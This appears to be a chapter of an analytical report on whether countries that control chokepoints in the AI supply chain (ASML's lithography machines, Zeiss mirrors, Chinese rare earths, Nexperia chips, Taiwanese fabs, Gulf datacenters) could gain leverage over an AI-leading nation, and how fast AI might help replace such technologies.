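*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that globalisation concentrated power, although many scholars had expected countries' dependence on one another to spread it widely. Companies seeking efficiency send their business through whichever bank, cable or factory already has the most connections, so a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's title refers to using economic ties in this way to coerce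 other states.

One example of a chokepoint is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. Banks built it in the 1970s to replace slow and insecure telex messages. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its European allies could together use it to shut a country's banks out of world finance.

To gain leverage from a hub on its territory, a government needs laws that let it give the hub orders. The US, for example, could collect much of the world's internet traffic but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the internet. If several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together.

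A supplier gets leverage from a chokepoint only if the buyer has no substitute, has only a small stockpile and cannot retaliate with greater harm, and the supplier can bear the lost trade. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, the buyer's substitutes and stockpile determine how much an embargo would hurt it (*C*), while the supplier's losses and the likely retaliation affect how probable the leader thinks an embargo is (*p*).

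Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, gives medical masks as an example of a market that was not a lasting chokepoint, because buyers could find substitutes. In January 2020, the US imported about three-quarters of its masks from China. When China kept its masks for its own people, American hospitals ran short, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

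Stockpiles help the buyer more than they seem to, because the supplier starts losing money before the buyer runs short. Suppose a buyer has six months of stock and needs two years to find another supplier. An embargo lasting the full two years would hurt the buyer for 18 months, but the supplier would lose sales from the first day. If the supplier can hold out for only five months, the embargo ends before the buyer's stock runs out.

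Retaliation can also take effect very quickly. In 2018 the US cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, including Qualcomm's chips. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased, and it survived only because Xi Jinping asked President Trump for a reprieve.

### From Zeiss's mirrors to Nvidia's chips

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them by printing patterns onto silicon wafers in many layers, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, which lets them print much finer patterns.

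EUV light is very hard to make. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000°C. Because air and glass absorb the light, it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. The finished processor also needs stacks of fast memory beside it, which come mostly from South Korea.

| Step | Who controls it | What gives Washington a hold |
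|---|---|---|
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss (Germany), the only maker | The mirrors go into ASML's machines, which fall under American rules |
| EUV light source | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, using lasers from Trumpf (Germany) | Cymer is on American soil |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of EUV; Nikon (Japan) competes in DUV | An American licence for EUV, American parts and software |
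| Making advanced chips | Mainly TSMC (Taiwan) | American tools, design software and customers |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | American tools, and Micron as an alternative |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US), with more than 85% of the market | Direct authority |

ASML depends on the US partly because it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and bought the leading American lithography company in 2001. Chipmakers also need tools that deposit and etch thin layers of material. Lithography equipment is mostly Dutch and Japanese, but American and Japanese companies dominate these other tools, according to CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*.

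Washington can turn this dependence into legal authority in two ways. It can claim control over foreign products whose share of American parts exceeds a threshold, which it can set at zero so that a single American component is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also control goods made abroad with American technology or software.

### Who moved whom in the Dutch negotiations

The Dutch already blocked ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and from 2022 to 2024 the US pressed them to block sales of its better DUV machines too. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that the US couldn't simply impose its wishes, "because the Americans need us too."

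Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, tested this claim by interviewing former senior officials from both governments. (Dylan is a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute.)

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and asks allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | The two governments reach an unpublished deal on DUV machines |
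| June 2023 | The Dutch require export licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines |
| September 2023 | The Dutch license ASML to keep shipping to China until January |
| October 2023 | The US extends its own rules to less advanced ASML machines |
| January 2024 | The Dutch revoke licences for two of the most advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Dutch adopt the American limits, so ASML again answers to The Hague |
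| December 2024 | The US uses the foreign direct product rule to control shipments of ASML machines from third countries |

There is some evidence that the Netherlands had leverage. The US restricted its own companies first, which a senior American official called a "down payment" to show allies that the US would share the cost. The Dutch also took months to act. In the meantime, China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

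Most of this evidence looks weaker on inspection. The US would not have restricted exports of its own equipment unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. Washington and the Dutch government had agreed the timetable in advance, and when Washington noticed how many machines ASML was shipping, the Dutch withdrew the licences. One former American official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

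The US could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One official called it a "pistol on the table". Officials said they held back mainly because President Biden had promised to repair alliances, and partly because allies might respond by designing American parts out of their machines. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Former officials may play down any pressure they felt, but none of them mentioned retaliation, even though ASML has a monopoly on the machines that make the best chips. Nobody proposed cutting off American customers, so the negotiations didn't test whether the Dutch could win something by doing so, but they did show that Washington wasn't worried about it. One administration's view of alliances protected the Dutch from harsher treatment, and its successors may not share that view.

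### China's rare earths

China did much better in 2025. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into the strong magnets used in cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Within weeks Ford temporarily closed a factory for lack of magnets, and the missile maker Raytheon was looking for new supplies of a mineral it needs for Tomahawks. The US scaled back its tariffs in exchange for relief from the export restrictions.

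In October, after the US tightened its export controls, China announced much broader ones that would cover products with even trace Chinese content (Baskaran 2025, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). Fishman reports that the US withdrew its new measures and began easing restrictions on the sale of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. This is the closest an AI laggard has come to using a chokepoint to obtain something the leader was withholding. But easing the chip restrictions may not have been purely a concession, because one camp in the Trump administration already wanted China to become "addicted" to American chips.

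China met all four conditions. A new rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing, and American manufacturers had little stock. The cost to China was small, since it earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. The US Geological Survey estimates that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion, roughly 180 times China's export earnings. That estimate may well be too high, but even a ratio a tenth as large would heavily favour China.

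The US gave in, although it could have hit back, for example by cutting Chinese companies off from the dollar or from jet engines. Fishman thinks these American chokepoints are harder to overcome than China's, but that Washington lacked the will to absorb economic pain. The economist Adam Posen argues instead that China can always answer with a stronger weapon. Fishman's explanation is less reassuring for a laggard, because a leader that AI had made much richer might be able to bear the pain.

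The truce is still fragile. In June 2026 China added ten American companies to its export control list (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026). On 9 November it extended the suspension of the October 2025 controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended until 27 January the suspension of restrictions on other critical minerals bound for the US (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

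China never suspended the licensing requirements it introduced in April 2025, which cover dysprosium and terbium, two of the most important magnet metals. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the truce's short extension "a reminder of who holds the switch". Licensing also lets China vary the pressure on buyers. *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) reports that shipments of yttrium, which is used in jet engines, rose in July.

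But China's use of its minerals chokepoint has made the US try harder to end its dependence. In February 2026, Vice President Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to discuss breaking China's monopoly on critical minerals.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in the Netherlands but owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took power over the company's decisions under a law it had last invoked in 1952. The government feared that the chief executive was improperly moving technology and money abroad, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares under a trustee.

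China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. That plant has nearly 80% of the company's capacity for the final stages of production, according to the Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026). According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Chinese subsidiary told its employees to ignore the Dutch headquarters. Honda had to close a factory in Mexico, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Bosch and three other suppliers came within days of halting some production.

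China let exports resume as part of its truce with the US, and on 19 November the Dutch suspended their order on the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. The Associated Press' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) quotes the minister as calling the suspension a "show of goodwill". Even so, European carmakers had no workaround until January 2026, according to Lawfare.

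In a dispute lasting weeks, China's control of Nexperia's factory mattered more than Dutch legal authority over the company. The Dutch court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech in November 2026, but Wingtech replied that they have no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

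The chips were old technology that other companies could make, but they still worked as a chokepoint because carmakers kept small stocks and needed months to approve a new part. A laggard can have leverage with a less advanced component if losing it would stop an assembly line before the buyer could replace it.

### Taiwan's chips as protection

Taiwan relies on American arms and would probably need American help in a war with China, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from the US. Its chip industry may protect it even without such a threat. If China invaded, the US would lose its main source of AI chips, which gives the US a reason to defend the island. China would also lose chips its own industry buys. People in Taiwan often call this protection the "silicon shield".

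China's dependence on Taiwanese chips now does less to deter it from invading. American export controls already deny Chinese companies the best AI chips, so China would lose less if war destroyed TSMC's factories. If the US were far ahead in AI and still dependent on Taiwan, China might even see the factories' destruction as a way to slow the US down. Fishman describes a similar dilemma for Washington, which could either keep China dependent on American technology and threaten to cut it off, to deter an invasion, or cut it off now, to make an invasion less likely to succeed.

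Moving production to Arizona weakens the American reason to defend Taiwan. TSMC began volume production there in late 2024 and later raised its planned investment to $165 billion. In 2025 it expected the finished site to have about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips. If American companies bought 60% of TSMC's output of those chips, Arizona could supply half of what they needed, and losing Taiwan would halve their supply instead of ending it.

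In practice, Arizona's factories could not yet replace even that half. They depend on engineers and research in Taiwan, and in 2025 the AI chips they made still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Taiwan also tries to keep TSMC's newest manufacturing processes at home. But each new plant in Arizona makes it easier for the United States to abandon Taiwan, and American pressure makes it hard for Taiwan to refuse to build more.

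The US has always had interests in Taiwan besides chips, including control of the western Pacific and the trust of Japan and South Korea. It might still defend Taiwan even if it no longer needed TSMC.

### Oil, gas and power equipment

Iran showed in 2026 that a much weaker state can use energy to put pressure on the United States, the AI leader. About 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. After the US and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers from other Gulf states stopped sailing, but those carrying Iranian oil continued.

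Fishman writes that soaring energy prices forced Washington to change its war aims. Washington also eased sanctions on Russian oil and lifted them on 140 million barrels of Iranian oil, less than a day and a half of world consumption. It did this even though the US exports more oil and gas than it imports. US datacenters run mostly on domestic energy, so the pressure came from fuel prices and voters, not from a shortage of power for AI. The Gulf exporters would find it hard to apply this pressure themselves, because they depend on the income and on American protection.

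Taiwan is much more exposed. It imports about 96% of its energy, generates more than 40% of its electricity from gas and can store only about 11 days' supply of gas. Before the war, it got roughly 30% of its liquefied gas from Qatar. If Taiwan lost those deliveries and couldn't replace them, its stocks would run out in about five weeks. A rich buyer can outbid others for gas from elsewhere, but that wouldn't help if a Chinese blockade stopped every tanker. Anyone who can cut off Taiwan's fuel can therefore cut off the AI leader's chips, even if they control no part of the chip industry.

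China has more leverage over batteries than over transformers. It makes most of the world's lithium batteries, which datacenters use for backup power. When China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, but American buyers can also get them from South Korea, Japan, Europe and Mexico. A Chinese embargo would therefore delay new datacenters, but existing ones would keep running as long as their equipment lasted.

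### Could Europe halt frontier AI?

ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all EUV machines, and all their mirrors come from Germany. A European embargo would cut off the supply of new machines, but chipmakers could still make AI chips with the ones they have. ASML makes about 70 machines a year, so if chipmakers already had 300, a two-year embargo would leave them with 300 instead of 440, about a third fewer. If half of those 300 were making chips for phones and other products, manufacturers could double AI chip output by switching them over.

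Withdrawing maintenance would do more damage. ASML's engineers work alongside the machines in customers' factories, and some of their skills come only from experience. If 4% of machines stopped each month without them, almost 40% would be out of use after a year. But customers would take parts from broken machines and try to hire the engineers, many of whom live near the factories and outside Europe's jurisdiction. Datacenters would keep the chips they already had. So Europe could slow the growth of AI, perhaps severely after a year or two, but it couldn't halt AI quickly.

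If Europe withheld EUV machines, the US could retaliate. It could stop Cymer from supplying light sources, which would shut down ASML's production line. It could also restrict cloud services, where four American companies have more than 70% of the world market, or withdraw intelligence and military support. Dylan concludes that withholding the machines would mean "mutually assured destruction at best". Because most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, Europe would have to cut off two other friendly countries to hurt the US, and would run short of chips itself.

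Europe's threat of an embargo would be most believable if Europe had little left to lose. In January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on European allies unless Denmark sold Greenland. If a future leader tried to take territory by force, Europeans might accept the cost of an embargo, but they would be much less likely to accept it over an unpaid share of AI income.

Suppliers would also have to agree among themselves. The Dutch government, rather than Europe as a whole, issues ASML's export licences, and Germany decides for Zeiss. In the Nexperia dispute, an analyst in the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry* said that leaders in Brussels hadn't known what the Dutch were planning. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race*, Liu (2026) proposes small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths and expects them to bargain together. But Liu also recalls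 that in 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers. Both countries are likely members of such a coalition.

A coalition needs less unity when its members control different essential steps in production than when they all sell the same product. Suppose five countries join an embargo and each has an 80% chance of resisting American pressure. If they all sell the same product, the embargo fails if any one of them gives in, and the chance that all five hold out is 33%. If each controls a different essential step, one holdout is enough to stop production, and the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. The real chance would be much lower, because the US would concentrate its retaliation on the last holdout. Members could raise it by agreeing beforehand to compensate whichever country the US punished.

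A supplier can also take a share of the gains without threatening anyone, by raising its prices. Dylan thinks ASML could charge much more as demand for AI chips grows. If it sells 70 EUV machines a year at about $200 million each, doubling the price would bring in another $14 billion a year. That is a lot of money for the Netherlands, but only 0.7% of the $2 trillion share in the earlier example.

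## How fast could a chokepoint technology be replaced with AI's help?

ASML can raise its prices, or threaten to withhold its machines, only while buyers can't get similar ones elsewhere. China has been trying to build its own machines under pressure from export controls, so its progress is the best available evidence of how long replacement takes. An AI leader would probably be faster, but how much faster depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up.

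### How an EUV machine makes and steers its light

In an EUV machine, a carbon dioxide laser turns tin droplets into plasma almost instantly, and the plasma emits the machine's light (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). Mirrors collect this light and direct it onto a mask, a reflective plate that carries the circuit pattern. More mirrors then project the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.

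Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the EUV light that hits them. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If a rival's mirrors reflected 65% instead of 70%, only about 1.3% would be left, and the rival would need a light source about twice as powerful to print as many chips.

A more powerful light source shortens exposures, so the machine can process more wafers per hour. ASML's recent machines have 600-watt sources and process about 220 wafers an hour, according to TechSpot. In February 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, partly by doubling how many droplets the machine fires per second. It plans to sell such sources before 2030, which would allow more than 330 wafers an hour.

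The mirrors must also be very smooth. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the surface of a mirror scaled up to the size of Germany could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror.

The machine's parts also have to stay aligned while some of them move violently. The mask accelerates as hard as a car that reaches 100 kilometres an hour in a fraction of a second, yet many tolerances are smaller than an atom. Even vibrations from passing traffic can push the machine out of tolerance. The laser gives off heat and the moving mask shakes its surroundings, so a component that works on a test bench may fail once engineers install it beside the others. Gilli and colleagues consider getting the components to work together harder than making any one of them.

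ASML buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. A machine has more than 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside them. The machine also needs products that ASML doesn't sell. A few Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the equipment that applies and develops it. Lasertec, also Japanese, has a near-monopoly on tools that inspect masks with EUV light. These companies have spent years adjusting their products to ASML's machine and to each other, so a country that copied the machine would still have to develop a matching set of chemicals and tools.

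Much of the knowledge involved is unwritten, so a stolen blueprint would not include it. Gilli and colleagues describe an ASML engineer who prevented a breakdown by feeling a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose.

### China's EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with components from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. It generates EUV light but hadn't made a working chip when the report was published in December 2025.

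The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic and that the optics were the main weakness. A lot of work would remain even after the first working chip. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019.

In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex presented another piece of the technology, an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts and 90% domestic parts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to commercialise it. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018. All else being equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would process five or six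 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for one with a 600-watt source.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that a group in Harbin has a more powerful source, which reaches about 100 watts by a different method. That is still a sixth of what ASML's production sources deliver, and a source is only one part of the machine.

Later news has not changed the picture much. In October, Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). Later that month, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quoted South Korean specialists who suspect that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the US that export controls are pointless. They doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years.

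China might also have an ASML machine to study. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected one had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published any evidence. A complete machine would show Chinese engineers how ASML arranged the parts, but not how to make them or keep them working together.

### The older machines

China has made more progress with immersion DUV machines, which put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Straits Times (July 2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from two Chinese lithography firms. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught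 in US-China squeeze*.

The Chinese machines still need testing, and it isn't clear how many wafers they can process or how accurately they align one layer with the next. They reportedly print features for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and can make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer several times. This method, multipatterning, is slower and produces more defective chips. Many critical components come from Japan, and delays in getting them have limited output, so Japan could still stop production.

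Export controls helped create this competitor. A chipmaker that could buy freely from ASML would have little reason to accept a worse machine, but Chinese companies now fear losing access to new machines and repairs. Sterling quotes Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center: "For Chinese customers it may be this or nothing."

### Ten more years, or fewer?

Analysts at the bank UBS think China is roughly where ASML was in 2004. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), they expect China to produce immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years, but not to develop EUV machines within a decade. They based the comparison on patents for light sources and lasers, which are a better measure of research activity than of whether a machine works in a factory.

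AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China could produce 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines. It treats China's 2025 prototype as about as advanced as the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. Chipmakers began producing 5-nanometre chips with ASML's EUV machines in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those shipments, and the same pace would put China at that point between 2037 and 2039. A second method, which counts from when each industry began serious work on EUV, gives 2038 to 2044. The paper forecasts Chinese DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

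UBS's date for DUV is probably earlier because it refers to an easier milestone, since a country can build many immersion machines before chipmakers can use them profitably at 7 nanometres. The 2028 and 2030 dates for EUV are also compatible with a forecast of the late 2030s, because they refer to working chips from a prototype. The later milestone matters more for leverage, because a buyer can't ignore an embargo until it can replace dozens of machines a year.

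A forecast based on ASML's history rests on a single case, and ASML was slow partly because it didn't know what would work. It tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and it nearly ran out of money. China knows that tin works and can draw on a $48 billion state fund. But ASML could work with Zeiss and TSMC, while most Chinese suppliers have much less experience. The late 2030s is a reasonable central estimate without much help from AI, but it could easily be off by several years.

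### What faster thinking would save

Suppose replacing a technology takes ten years, of which 40% is thinking and 60% is building and testing. Thinking here includes design, simulation, programming and working out why a test failed. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster and the building and testing *r* times faster, the replacement takes

*4/s + 6/r* years

If only the thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years instead of four, but the building still takes six, for a total of 6.4 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce the total to six years.

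| Thinking is faster by | Building and testing is faster by | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 10 years |
| 10 times | No change | 6.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.6 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year |

Automated laboratories could provide some of the speed-up in the second column by running experiments day and night and testing hundreds of mirror coatings or resists at once. Better simulations could also make some experiments unnecessary. Avoiding half of the building and testing would save as much time as doing all of it twice as fast.

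Automated factories would help make the parts. A robot workshop that could deliver a redesigned component in a day instead of a month would let engineers correct many more mistakes each year. But the leader would first have to build the workshop and make its tools precise enough, and robots that can assemble cars can't necessarily polish a mirror to within a fraction of an atom's width.

Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine can run for six months has to run it for six months, or find a faster test that reveals the same faults. If one of the six years of building and testing is spent on such fixed-length tests, a tenfold speed-up of everything else cuts the ten-year project to 1.9 years rather than one.

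The 40% share for thinking is an assumption. ASML took 18 years to get from prototype to commercial use, which suggests that building and testing could take more than 60% of the time. If thinking took only 20%, making it ten times faster would shorten a ten-year project to 8.2 years. But ASML's engineers also spent much of those 18 years puzzling over failures or waiting for suppliers and money, so we can't tell from this history how the time divides between thinking and building and testing.

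Unwritten know-how is harder to fit into the formula. AI can't read what nobody has recorded, and an engineer may need years of practice to develop a feel for a cooling hose. But a leader could put sensors throughout its machines and cameras over its technicians' workbenches, then train AI on the data. The recordings from Shenzhen might also be useful for training. If this works, the leader would need far fewer years of practice, because every copy of the AI could learn from every machine.

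### What AI has contributed so far

The clearest results are in chip design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit. Google planned to use the simplified circuit in its next AI chip. The change improved a circuit that experts had already optimised, but only slightly.

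AI has also helped with one step of chip manufacturing. Light blurs very fine patterns, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to make the printed one correct. Working out the distortions takes enormous computing power. In 2024, Nvidia said TSMC was starting to use its software for this in production, and that generative AI had roughly doubled the speed of a calculation that Nvidia's chips had already made much faster.

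Both results concern work done on a computer. There is much less evidence that AI has shortened the development of EUV mirrors, light sources or resists. AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already be useful because EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, but it gives no measured speed-up and treats AI's effect as a large source of uncertainty. For now, the tenfold figure for thinking is plausible for programming and simulation, but any large figure for building and testing rests on forecasts about robots.

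China's progress should provide more evidence soon. Its best AI models trail the leading public ones by only months, so its lithography engineers can already use much of what today's AI offers. If the EUV prototype makes working chips before 2028, that would suggest the historical forecasts are too slow, although it wouldn't show how much AI had helped.

### Going around ASML's design

A leader could also look for another way to print fine patterns. The American startup xLight wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it to several machines in a factory. Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports that the company was raising $350 million and that its chairman is Pat Gelsinger, who used to run Intel. xLight would supply light to ASML's machines and has been seeking a deal with ASML, so even if it succeeded, the US would still need the mirrors from Germany and the rest of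 the machine from the Netherlands.

Another American company, Substrate, is trying to build a complete machine that prints chips with X-rays. Such a machine would threaten ASML's position much more directly, though AI Futures Project considers the effort more speculative. In China, researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light from electrons circling in a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and have reportedly received funding for a test site.

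Gilli and colleagues think a new method is China's most rational bet, because ASML's decades of experience with tin droplets would matter less. The argument is stronger for an AI leader, because superhuman AI might be much better at finding a new design than at reproducing the know-how of thousands of Dutch and German technicians. But new designs also need resists, masks and years of testing, and no new design is close to replacing ASML's machines today.

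The leader could also accept worse chips. Older DUV machines can make 7-nanometre chips, and a country with cheap energy and many automated factories might tolerate the chips' higher cost and power consumption. It would also depend less on ASML, since Nikon makes DUV machines too and far more DUV than EUV machines are already in use.

### Stockpiles and servicing

Stockpiling machines weakens an embargo long before the buyer can make its own, and so far it has protected China far more than domestic production has. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports that 270 of the 343 machines are ASML models that can make 7-nanometre chips. China plans to build 20 machines in 2027, and at that rate building 343 would take about 17 years.

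The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML lithography machines to last three years, according to *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (Dexter, 2026). A supplier that gives months of warning before an embargo may therefore sell the buyer what it needs to withstand the embargo.

Servicing restores some of the supplier's leverage. An EUV machine needs constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. ASML has about 10,000 customer-support engineers, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* concludes that ASML's machines aren't worth much without the company's support.

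Suppose a leader needs 3.4 years to replace EUV machines, as in the third row of the table. At the failure rate of 4% a month assumed earlier, only about 19% of its existing machines would still be running when the replacements arrived. If the leader kept losses to 1% a month, about 66% would still be running. A supplier that wants lasting leverage should therefore worry at least as much about others learning to repair its machines as about others copying them.

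Keeping old machines running is also easier for AI than building new ones. AI could search records of past faults, rewrite software and guide technicians through repairs. Chinese factories already keep older ASML machines working with outside engineers and grey-market parts. ASML is still allowed to do basic maintenance in China, so nobody has yet seen how well the factories would manage without it. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban servicing at the main Chinese chipmakers, but it had not become law by August 2026.

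As China progresses, a supplier also loses different parts of its leverage at different times. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* notes that the Dutch government's export licences cover DUV machines, which China may be able to replace within five years. The Netherlands could therefore lose its influence over Chinese chipmaking while ASML still has a monopoly on the most advanced machines.

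### Why an AI leader would be faster than China

China is trying to catch up while other countries deny it equipment and expertise. If the United States were the AI leader and wanted to replace ASML, it would start with better AI and a much stronger industrial position than China has.

| What the copier needs | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Prototypes of 15 and about 100 watts | Cymer, which makes ASML's sources in San Diego |
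| Mirrors | Well short of Zeiss's quality | No domestic equivalent of Zeiss |
| Other chipmaking tools | Export controls block many of the best | American companies are among the leaders |
| Photoresist | Less than 1% domestic even for DUV | Mostly Japanese, with an American alternative in development |
| Machines to study | Salvaged parts | Working EUV machines in American factories |
| Chipmakers to test with | Younger companies with less experience | Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants |

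The US could also hire ASML's engineers openly and ask Japan for resists and mask-inspection tools. Replacing Zeiss's mirrors would probably be its hardest task, so a German embargo on them, if Germany dared to impose one, would stay effective longer than an embargo on any part that an American or Japanese company already makes.

But the US has had less reason to try than China, which started because it was cut off. As long as ASML keeps selling, building a substitute means spending billions of dollars on a worse machine. If the US waited until Europe refused to sell, the replacement time in the table would start on the first day of the embargo.

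AI could also make each year of delay more expensive. Suppose an embargo on a supplier's machines would cost the leader $1 trillion a year for the ten years it took to replace them. If AI cut the replacement time to 3.4 years, but also made the economy grow so fast that each year without new machines cost $3 trillion, the embargo would still cost about $10 trillion. The supplier could therefore keep much of its leverage for a while even as its technology became easier to replace.

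A leader that planned to break its promise could avoid a gap in supply by developing the substitute first. It could keep buying from ASML in the meantime and stop paying the promised share only when its own machines worked. Most of the replacement time would then have passed before the supplier had any reason to impose an embargo.

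## Does hosting a foreign AI datacenter give the host country leverage?

An AI leader that runs short of electricity or building sites at home may put some of its datacenters abroad. The host country's police could then switch off the computers, which would hurt the leader much sooner than an embargo on machines or minerals. But the host couldn't make the AI work for it without the owner's help.

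### What each side controls

The host controls the land, the electricity, the cooling water, physical access to the site and the courts. The AI company controls the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), the keys that decrypt them, and the software updates. The leading country's government controls the supply of replacement chips through export licences.

A company that doesn't trust its host can keep its model weights encrypted. Each time a server starts, it must send evidence that it is running approved software to the company's key server, perhaps in Virginia. The key server releases a key only after receiving this evidence, and the chips hold the key in protected memory. Cutting the power wipes the key, and the weights stay unreadable until the company releases another.

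A host that had the hardware to itself for months might get around this. In 2025, academic researchers extracted keys from protected server processors by attaching cheap equipment to the memory. But a stolen copy of a released model would soon be no better than a free download, because the best open-weight models trail the public frontier by about three months. An unreleased model would be worth far more, so a company has good reason not to keep one in a foreign datacenter.

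### How much of the leader's computing power is in the Gulf?

The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach five gigawatts (GW), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will supply OpenAI with 1 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, listed no running capacity, though its latest satellite picture was a year old. It projected the first 200 megawatts (MW) for December 2026 and the full 1 GW for January 2028. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE will probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites because of Iran's strikes.

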